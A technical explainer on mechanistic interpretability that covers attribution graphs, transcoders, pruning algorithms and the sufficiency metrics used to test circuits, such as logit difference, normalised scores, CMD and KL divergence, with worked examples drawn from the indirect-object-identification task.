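# Sufficiency, Necessity and Completeness Tests for Attribution Graphs

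## Circuits, ablation and attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes are small pieces of the model's internal activity, and each arrow has a number for how strongly one piece contributed to the next. Researchers use these graphs to support claims about how a model produces its outputs. For example, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the model Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" and not "a" because it already represents the word "accountant". A raw graph can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it before anyone reads it, and the part that remains may not be the part that produced the output.

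Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow, already had tests for claims of this kind. A researcher proposes that a small part of a model, called a circuit, is responsible for a behaviour, then disables either the circuit or everything else and looks at what the model can still do. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives on the circuit alone, necessary if the behaviour suffers without it, and complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. Researchers developed these tests for circuits, which are rather different from attribution graphs, starting with how they are produced.

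### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. At each position, the model carries a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer then adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the update as h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l), where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

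Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the positions so far, and uses those weights to copy information through a fixed linear map. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function between two linear maps. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into logits. Since every component adds to the same stream, we can speak of one component's contribution to a logit, though this is approximate because normalisation steps rescale the stream.

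### Circuits, ablation and a running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as responsible for some behaviour, and everything outside it is the complement. Node size varies widely between studies. Nodes were originally features, meaning interpretable directions in a model's activations, while Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads. Rai and colleagues count work on both kinds of node as circuit research.

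A circuit cannot run by itself, because later layers need a value for every input, including inputs from the complement. Ablation provides these values. During an otherwise normal run, the experimenter overwrites an activation so that it no longer carries its usual information, and later layers compute on the replacement. Wang and colleagues define a circuit's output as the output of the full model with the complement ablated. The replacement value, called the ablation baseline, can be zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. This choice can affect the results; Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and switched to averages.

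The indirect object identification task of Wang and colleagues has since become a standard test case. Each sentence introduces two names and then repeats one, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes them.

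They measured success mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Since the softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of 3.56 on a given sentence makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The logit difference compares only the two names, which suits a study of how the model tells them apart. It doesn't measure the probability given to other words, which was substantial, since the correct name received only 49% on average. It also stays the same when both names' logits rise equally.

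### From MLP layers to features

The first obstacle to drawing a finer graph is that the natural small unit, the single neuron of an MLP layer, often responds to several unrelated things. Transcoders are a way round it. A transcoder is a separately trained module that reads the same input as an MLP layer and tries to reproduce its output, passing through a much wider intermediate vector z on the way:

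z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc), and output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, and f is a function such as ReLU that never returns a negative value. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. It rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many entries of z being active at once. Each entry of z is a feature. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer, most of which are zero on any given token. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output words it makes more or less likely.

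*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced circuit tracing through such features. Its algorithm extends paths backwards one step at a time, keeps only the strongest at each step and merges them into a graph. The widely used version, from the AI company Anthropic, is described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which mostly uses cross-layer transcoders. Their features read from the stream at one layer but contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs because a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies that keep amplifying the same information. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer.

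Neurons can also serve as nodes, and the case against them looks weaker than it did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the steps below would also work on neurons.

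### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer swapped for the transcoder's reconstruction and the attention heads left unchanged. It works as a language model, but less well than the original. Using their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. Small reconstruction errors at one layer carry into the next and compound.

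A 50% match is too loose to explain a particular output, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position. They add those differences back in as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

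The local replacement model matches the original model exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that reconstructed nothing would match just as well once its errors were added back, because the errors would then be the entire MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues note that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. The recorded constants no longer fit if the prompt changes or the activations are disturbed far enough.

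With attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, and transcoder features replacing the MLPs' nonlinear step, each feature's input is a linear weighted sum of the activations before it.

### Nodes and edges

The graph of a local replacement model has four types of node. Each prompt token has a node, and so does each candidate output token. Hanna and Ameisen include as many output tokens as they need to cover 95% of the next-token probability, up to ten. A feature has a separate node for each position where it is active. Error nodes hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the missing part came from.

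The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source was on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two. To get w, take the vectors that s writes into the stream, carry them forward along every route that involves only the stream itself and the frozen attention heads, and measure how far the result lines up with the direction that t reads. A source with activation 2 and a weight of 3 into the target gives an edge of 6. Token and error nodes have no separate activation, and their own vectors play the part of a(s) times the written vectors. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, constant offsets aside, so the graph is an exact ledger of the local replacement model on that prompt.

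One backward pass gives all the edges into one target node, and the program repeats this for each target. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) published *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that does this for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen used it to trace prompts in anywhere from seconds to a minute or two each, after capping the graph at the 7,500 most influential features.

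### Pruning

A person can read only a small fraction of the attribution graph, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it with an algorithm that uses only the matrix of edge weights.

It starts by discarding signs: each edge weight becomes its absolute value. (They mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative.) It then divides the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1, and calls the resulting matrix A. An entry of A is the fraction of one node's total input, by size, that arrives from another. To count indirect routes as well, it sums over paths of every length:

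B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entries of A² sum over two-step paths, those of A³ sum over three-step paths, and so on, where each path's weight is the product of the fractions along it. The series is finite because no path loops back on itself. A node's influence is its entry in the output token's row of B. If there are several output tokens, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

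An invented graph has one token, one error node, two features F and G, and one output logit. The token feeds F with weight 3 and G with weight 5, and the error node feeds F with weight −1. F raises the logit by 6, while G lowers it by 2. After the normalisation, F gets 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the error node, G gets all of its input from the token, and the logit gets 0.75 from F and 0.25 from G.

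| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.75 × 0.75 through F, plus 1 × 0.25 through G | 0.81 | 41% |
| Feature F | 0.75 direct | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| Feature G | 0.25 direct | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Error node | 0.25 × 0.75 through F | 0.19 | 9% |

The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them in order until they account for about 80% of the total. Here the token and F together make up 78%, and adding G would exceed 80%, so the program removes G and the error node. (Hanna and Ameisen describe the rule as taking the smallest set that reaches 80%, which would keep G. On a real graph the two versions differ by a single node.) G was the only node in the graph that lowered the logit, but the ranking doesn't reflect this because the first step discards G's sign.

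Paths begin at the token and the error node, whose influences sum to 1. Ameisen and colleagues use divisions like this one to derive two summary scores, graph completeness and graph replacement, which measure how much of a graph depends on features and tokens rather than errors.

To prune edges, the program normalises again over the surviving nodes and scores each edge as its entry in A times the influence of the node it points to. For an output token, it uses the token's probability as its influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score. In the invented graph, the token is F's only remaining input, so the second normalisation counts it as all of F's input and leaves out the quarter that came from the error node.

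With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, depending on the length of the prompt. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they picked the thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size, and the choice makes a large difference. On one prompt about completing an acronym, a node threshold of 0.95 left 236 nodes, 0.8 left 55, and 0.7 left 27. They also describe the default as giving up only 20% of the "behavior explained". This overstates what was measured, because the 20% is a share of influence, which is computed from the edge weights, and the procedure never runs the model without the pruned nodes.

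### Two ways of choosing the parts

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the two-names task with a method called path patching. They paired a sentence such as the one about Mary and John with a copy in which three unrelated random names replace the originals. They then ran the model on the original sentence but, along chosen paths out of one attention head, substituted what that head had computed on the copy. If the average logit difference over many sentence pairs fell sharply, the head was carrying information that the task requires. Patching the direct paths to the logits identified a handful of late heads. Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input. They ended with 26 heads, 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and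 a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Drawing an attribution graph for the same sentence requires neither a second sentence nor a measure of success. Hanna and colleagues present this as a convenience, but it also changes what the graph includes. The random-names copy keeps the grammar of the original, so a component that merely signals that a name should come next does the same thing in both sentences, and patching it changes little. A graph for the output "Mary" lacks this contrast and will include that component if its weights are large. Hanna and Ameisen encountered this in their "accountant" graphs, where only a modest share of the influence ran through the features for the planned word. They suspect that much of the rest ran through features that signal an article should come next and raise both "a" and "an". The circuit-tracer library lets users trace back from a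 logit difference, which cancels equal effects on both words, but by default it explains the most likely output tokens.

The two methods also use almost entirely different nodes. Wang and colleagues used attention heads and left the MLP layers running as normal. In an attribution graph, features stand in for the MLP layers, and the attention patterns are held constant. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the resulting limitation with a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier word. The two-names task should be hard for attribution graphs for the same reason, since its middle step, steering attention away from John, is a change in an attention pattern.

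A pruned graph is a narrower claim than a circuit chosen by its average effect over thousands of sentences, because it covers one prompt rather than a task. Its nodes may not recur on the next prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) study the two-names task using cross-layer transcoder features in two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. They score each feature by multiplying the difference in its activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt by the sensitivity of a chosen measure, such as the logit difference, to the feature's output. For each prompt, they keep a fixed number of top-scoring features, between 50 and 800. This restores the contrast between prompts and the focus on a task, though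 the score is still a gradient-based estimate of what patching would do. A standard attribution graph lacks even the contrast between prompts, because it selects nodes using a product of normalised weights from a single run, before any intervention on the model.

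## Sufficiency: what survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, an experimenter ablates everything outside it, runs the model and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Most papers on circuits report some version of this test, usually called "faithfulness". The scoring method varies between versions, and the choice can reverse which of two circuits scores higher.

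### Two formulas

Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the average logit difference of a circuit C over the sentences of the two-names task, and F(M) for that of the full model. Their measure is the gap between the two:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's logit difference, F(M), is 3.56. The 26-head circuit falls short of this by 0.46, so F(C) is 3.10, or 87% of the full model's value. On a sentence with exactly these logit differences, the circuit would give "Mary" about 22 times the probability of "John", and the full model would give it about 35 times.

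The 87% treats a logit difference of zero as the point where nothing is left. But a model with everything ablated may not score zero, so later papers measure what it does score and count from there. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the score as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the chosen metric and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component ablated. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) has the same formula, with each m averaged over the dataset before the division. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ablate by substituting activations from a corrupted prompt. An empty circuit is then the same as the model running on the corrupted prompt, and m(∅) is its score there.

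One example is the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". The metric is the probability of "are" minus that of "is". It is 0.25 for the full model, −0.30 on the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", and 0.23 for the circuit. The simple ratio is 0.23/0.25, or 0.92. The normalised score, which subtracts the corrupted value from both numbers before dividing, is 0.53/0.55, or 0.96. A worse circuit that made "are" and "is" equally likely would have a simple ratio of 0 but a normalised score of 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. So when the corrupted prompts call for the opposite answer, a normalised score of around a half can mean that the circuit has no preference between the answers.

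This is less of a problem in their version of the two-names task, where the corrupted sentence has a third name in place of the second "John". "Mary" and "John" are then about equally likely, so m(∅) is close to zero and the two calculations roughly agree.

### Scores above 1

Both calculations can give scores outside the range 0 to 1. Some model components work against the behaviour under study, and ablating the complement removes any of these that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logits of the names they attend to. A circuit without such heads can have a larger logit difference than the full model, which gives a score above 1. A normalised score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the model with every component ablated.

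*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses prompts that list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The metric, called the margin, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For single-token labels this equals the logit difference, because the softmax's normalising term cancels. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified heads that copy the labels of matching examples, and others, which they call brakes, that suppress whichever label came last.

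For the sufficiency test, they kept the chosen heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position with its output on a comparable prompt. They did not intervene at earlier positions, so the test covers only the last stage, in which the model reads an answer off labels it has already processed. The table below converts the changes they report into margins and adds the normalised score.

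| Heads kept at the final position | Margin, labels like "foo" | Score | Margin, labels like "quil" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1 | 1.14 | 1 |
| None | −0.14 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Random set, about 79 heads | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| 79 chosen heads | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random set, 189 heads | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| 189 chosen heads | 1.44 | 2.3 | 2.40 | 2.3 |

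The random sets come from the same layers as the chosen heads and do about as well as no heads at all, so not just any 79 heads would work. Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label. The simple ratio gives 49% for labels like "foo" and 59% for labels like "quil", whereas the normalised score gives 59% and 51%, so which kind of label scores higher depends on the formula.

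The set of 189 heads, about 16% of the model's total, produces more than twice the intact model's margin. Gao and Gao attribute this to the later-layer heads that are still missing, which on balance reduce the margin, and they conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That conclusion seems generous, because a subgraph that more than doubles the margin has lost something the model normally uses. By the gap measure of Wang and colleagues, the larger set matches the model less closely (gaps of 0.89 and 1.26) than the smaller one does (0.28 and 0.47).

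### Scoring over a range of sizes

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers were using one word for two goals: finding the components that help a model do a task, and finding every component that affects the task in either direction. Their benchmark has a separate metric for each goal. Both metrics evaluate a method of finding circuits, so they don't depend on the cutoff chosen for any one circuit.

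The method under test ranks the model's edges. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them, and computes the normalised score f at each size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. Leaving out edges that suppress the behaviour would improve CPR and worsen CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a research competition that used the benchmark, recommends CMD when the aim is to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour. That aim is closer to what people want from attribution graphs.

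On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, ranking the edges at random gives a CMD of 0.75, while the best methods get 0.02 or 0.03. A method would get 0.75 if its circuits scored 0 at every size up to half the edges and the full model scored 1.

These areas depend mostly on large circuits, because the horizontal axis is the share of edges. Suppose a method scored 0 at every size up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.07, which looks excellent next to 0.75, even though every circuit small enough to study would fail. For a claim about a small subgraph, the score at that size is more informative than the area.

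The benchmark also tests information flow routes, a method that picks edges from a normal run without ablating anything. It keeps an edge if what one component writes is similar to what the next one reads. Its CMD on the two-names task was 0.42 in GPT-2 small, well behind the best methods, and 0.83 in Llama-3.1 8B, worse than the 0.74 from random ranking. Attribution graphs also get their edges from a single normal run. They use different nodes and weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a good reason to test their subgraphs instead of assuming that large weights show what is necessary for the behaviour.

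### What averaging hides

The 87% is a ratio of two averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that one could instead compute the percentage for each prompt and average those:

ratio of means = E[F(C)] / E[F(M)], and mean of ratios = E[F(C) / F(M)]

where F now stands for the logit difference on a single prompt and E for the average over prompts. Take an invented case with two prompts, on which the full model's logit differences are 5.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 4.0 and 1.0. The ratio of means is 5.0/5.5, or 91%. The two separate ratios are 80% and 200%, and their mean is 140%. On the circuit of Wang and colleagues, Miller and colleagues likewise found substantially higher percentages with the mean of ratios.

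Miller and colleagues also found that the percentages varied widely between prompts. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences, and they advise researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. The gap measure has the same weakness because it averages before comparing. If a circuit overshot the model by 2 on half the sentences and undershot by 2 on the rest, its gap would be zero.

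Part of the spread in scores depends on how the sentences are worded. Miller and colleagues got higher scores on sentences that introduce the repeated name first than on sentences that introduce it second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found automatically in GPT-2 on one variant of the task against other variants. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on that variant and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on the three-person sentences scored −0.85 even on those sentences. Averaging scores across such variants would give a number that doesn't describe any of them.

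An attribution graph explains one prompt, so it has no average to fall back on. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, encountered the problem when they looked for circuits behind a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Their metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. They give these three examples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

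| Question | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The scores differ slightly from those calculated from the other columns, presumably because of rounding. On the first question, corrupting the prompt barely changes the metric, so the formula divides by a small number. On the second question, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the original. This makes the denominator negative, so a circuit that does worse than the model scores above 1.

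Wu and Barez propose a bounded score instead, which the last column shows:

1 − min( |m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)| , 1 )

It penalises deviations in both directions and stays between 0 and 1. However, it still divides by the same gap, and the cap makes it impossible to tell how large a failure is. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both get 0, though they differ from the model by 0.14 and 1.09 respectively. For a single prompt, it seems safest to report the three raw values next to any score, and to choose a prompt where ablating everything clearly changes the metric.

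Selecting edges from one prompt is harder too. Wu and Barez chose 1,000-edge circuits in GPT-2 small for individual two-names sentences, and these recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average. A circuit of the same size chosen over the whole dataset recovered about 65%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first averages over separate sentences and the second is for the dataset as a whole. Wu and Barez suggest that an irrelevant edge can score high on importance for one prompt by chance, and that averaging over a dataset reduces this effect.

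Single-prompt circuits can still do well if the search is good enough. Wu and Barez tried several candidates and kept the best. The resulting circuits had 1.3% of the Llama model's edges, or about 5,000, and recovered roughly 60% of its performance on a question from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. A method that takes its first candidate may miss these small sufficient subgraphs.

### Choosing what to measure at the output

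The metrics so far compare the correct answer with one or a few wrong ones, so a circuit can match the model perfectly on them and still predict very different text. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.4%, while the circuit gives them 7% and 0.2% and spreads the rest over other words. In both cases "Mary" is 35 times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is identical and the sufficiency score is 1, even though the circuit gives "Mary" only one-seventh of the probability that the full model does.

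Two common metrics cover the whole vocabulary. If P(v) is the full model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the circuit's, then

KL divergence = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ), and total variation = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

In the example above, the total variation is 0.43, meaning that 43% of the probability has moved to different tokens. KL divergence has no upper limit and rises sharply when the circuit makes a token nearly impossible. If the full model gives some token 1% and the circuit gives it one in a trillion, this adds 0.23 to the KL divergence (using natural logarithms) but only 0.005 to the total variation. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) chose total variation in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* because they wanted a measure that depends mainly on the tokens to which the model gives high probability.

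Kervadec and colleagues' method, s-Trace, looks for a subgraph of a given size that reproduces the full model's next-token distribution on one text. It scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of everything arriving at the same node. This resembles the normalisation used to prune attribution graphs, although here the edges are those of the original model. s-Trace starts from the last token in the last layer and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge connected to the subgraph so far. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compared the output with the full model's. They tested 26 subgraph sizes on thousands of Wikipedia passages, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

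About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. With about 1%, the subgraph recovered between 40% and 60% of the probability mass, and going beyond 60% took roughly ten times as many edges. The 0.1% subgraph is therefore sufficient or badly insufficient depending on whether the claim is about the top token or the whole distribution. These sizes are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller subgraphs, and setting edges to zero can push a model into states it never normally reaches.

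Getting the top token right may also be a weak test. Kervadec and colleagues found that texts whose most likely next token is a common word need smaller subgraphs, and they infer that the smallest subgraphs mostly capture shallow statistics such as word frequency. They warn that simplified task metrics can produce degenerate circuits.

The metric also matters earlier, when a method uses it to choose the edges. In one task, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov had GPT-2 small name the category a word belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems". When they ranked edges by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on KL divergence, a circuit of 2,000 edges reached a full score, while circuits based on directly measured effects did not. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov cautioned that the gradient-based circuit might have scored well by leaving out important heads that work against the right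 answer.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

A high sufficiency score is evidence that the subgraph can produce the measured share of the metric on the tested prompts when everything else is set to the chosen replacement values. It doesn't show that the intact model relies on the subgraph, or that no other subgraph would do as well. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit whose gap was at least as small.

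Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits for the two-names task in GPT-2. They trained an on-off mask over the model's edges so that the remaining subgraph would perform the task with all other edges set to zero. They then trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each just under 4% of the total, and both ranked the correct name higher on 100% of the sentences. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, while two random subgraphs of those sizes would share about 46.

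Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the procedure to get 20 high-quality subgraphs, and the number of edges shared by all of them fell with each one they added. They also found a three-edge subgraph that performs the task, and after banning any one of its edges they could still find other subgraphs that worked. They conclude that even in normal operation a model has several distinct mechanisms for one task, with little overlap between them, and that a discovered circuit is one valid description among many.

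The experiment clearly shows that more than one circuit can pass the test, but the conclusion about normal operation is less secure. Accuracy here only requires the correct name to be more likely than the other one, which is much easier than matching the logit difference, let alone the whole distribution. The masks were also trained to pass the test, so training may have produced routes that work when everything else is set to zero but contribute little in the intact model.

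The complement of the first subgraph, meaning everything outside it, includes 93% of the second. Yet when Chen, Jin and colleagues ran this complement, it gave the correct name the higher score only 46% of the time. Either the few shared edges are crucial or the additional edges interfere with the second subgraph. Both possibilities give another reason to doubt that the two subgraphs are independent mechanisms running side by side.

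An attribution graph has one advantage over these trained masks, which is that its pruning algorithm doesn't use ablation scores. If a pruned graph did well on a sufficiency test, it would therefore be harder to dismiss the result as a product of the search.

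## Running a pruned attribution graph as a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their two-names circuit by ablating attention heads and letting the rest of GPT-2 small run as usual. A pruned attribution graph is harder to run. Its nodes belong to a local replacement model that consists partly of constants recorded from one prompt, and no nodes represent how attention patterns are computed. To ablate everything outside the graph, researchers must first decide what counts as outside it and which model to run, and these decisions can change the score a great deal.

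The invented graph used earlier to explain pruning illustrates this. A token feeds feature F with weight 3 and feature G with weight 5, and an error node feeds F with weight −1. F raises the logit by 6 and G lowers it by 2. Ignoring constant offsets, F's activation is 2 and the logit is 4. Pruning kept the token and F, which together have 78% of the influence. Suppose we switch off G and use the logit with both features off, which is 0, as the empty circuit's score.

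| Error node | Feature F | Activation of F | Logit | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at its recorded value | Recomputed from its inputs | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Set to zero | Recomputed from its inputs | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Set to zero | Held at its recorded value | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

None of these scores is near 0.78, because influence doesn't account for signs. Pruning removed G, the only feature that lowers the logit, and setting the error node to zero also removes a negative input to F. In the last row, F is held at its recorded value, so we could delete the token too and still get a logit of 6. That test therefore checks only the arrow from F to the output. A test of the whole graph has to recompute the kept features from their remaining inputs.

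### What counts as outside the graph

Pruned features are clearly outside the circuit, and so are features that were never active on the prompt, although the graph has no nodes for them. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer model, an average token activates about 88 of the 10 million features. Ablation changes the input to all the inactive features, and some may cross their thresholds and switch on. The definition of a circuit places these features in the complement, so clamping them to zero is the consistent choice. But clamping also blocks a response to the ablation that the original model might have.

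Pruning removes far more edges than nodes. If the experimenter ablates only the pruned nodes, the surviving features can still influence each other through the deleted edges between them. A good score would then support the choice of features but not the choice of edges. This is easy to fix in the local replacement model, where each feature's input is a sum over its incoming edges, because the experimenter can leave out the terms for the deleted edges.

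The hardest choice is how to treat error nodes. An error node's recorded value depends on the prompt and may contain part of the answer, so holding every error node at that value gives the graph information that doesn't come from its features. If the transcoder reconstructed nothing, even a graph without features would then reproduce the model's prediction. Setting the errors to zero removes this information, but it also penalises the graph for the transcoder's failures. A useful check is to hold the errors fixed and ablate every feature. If the model still gives the same answer, a high score for the graph is weak evidence about its features.

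The share of the input that error nodes supply varies a lot between graphs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features through text-to-image models. Its graphs explain the input to one chosen feature instead of an output token. Pruning removes feature nodes but keeps all error nodes, so that reconstruction gaps aren't mistaken for missing structure. In 51 pruned graphs for image features, other features supplied 46% of the explained input on average and error nodes supplied 30%. (The error nodes here include features that the program had no budget to trace further.) In 35 graphs for text features, the shares were 84% and 3.5%. An ablation test that kept the error nodes would therefore be fairly strict on the text graphs and lenient on the image graphs.

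Attention patterns are easy to overlook because they aren't nodes. In the two-names task, the late heads' recorded patterns already point to Mary and away from John. If the experimenter freezes them, those heads keep copying from Mary's position even after every feature that responds to the repeated "John" is ablated. The experimenter would then credit the graph with a step it doesn't contain. Ameisen and colleagues describe a likely case, in which their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer, and they suspect it mainly steers attention. If so, a run with frozen patterns could succeed without the features for "National", while a run that recomputes the patterns could fail.

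Freezing the attention patterns is reasonable if the claim is only that the graph explains the output given where the model attended. The score is misleading if someone reads it as support for a full explanation. The normalisation denominators can also be either frozen or recomputed. Removing most features usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the original model would divide by a smaller number and scale up what is left. Freezing the denominators prevents this rescaling, which could raise or lower the score.

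### How sparse feature circuits handled errors and early layers

Researchers faced some of these decisions before the current attribution graphs existed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. They studied how Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, produces singular or plural verbs after openings such as "The parents". They estimated each node's effect from gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold and set everything else to its average value over the dataset.

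These circuits included error terms as ordinary nodes when their estimated effect was large enough. On average across four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance. That count slightly understates the circuit's size, because one error node is a whole vector and can hold as much information as many features. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors disrupted the model severely and limited the score that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage. Attribution graphs have only MLP errors, so the second result is the relevant one, though it comes from a very small model.

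Marks and colleagues also started the test at layer 2, leaving the earlier layers intact. Components in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained words absent from the sentences used to find the circuit. Even with those layers intact, an 86-node circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" scored only 0.21. They had set a high threshold for this circuit so that they could label every node by hand.

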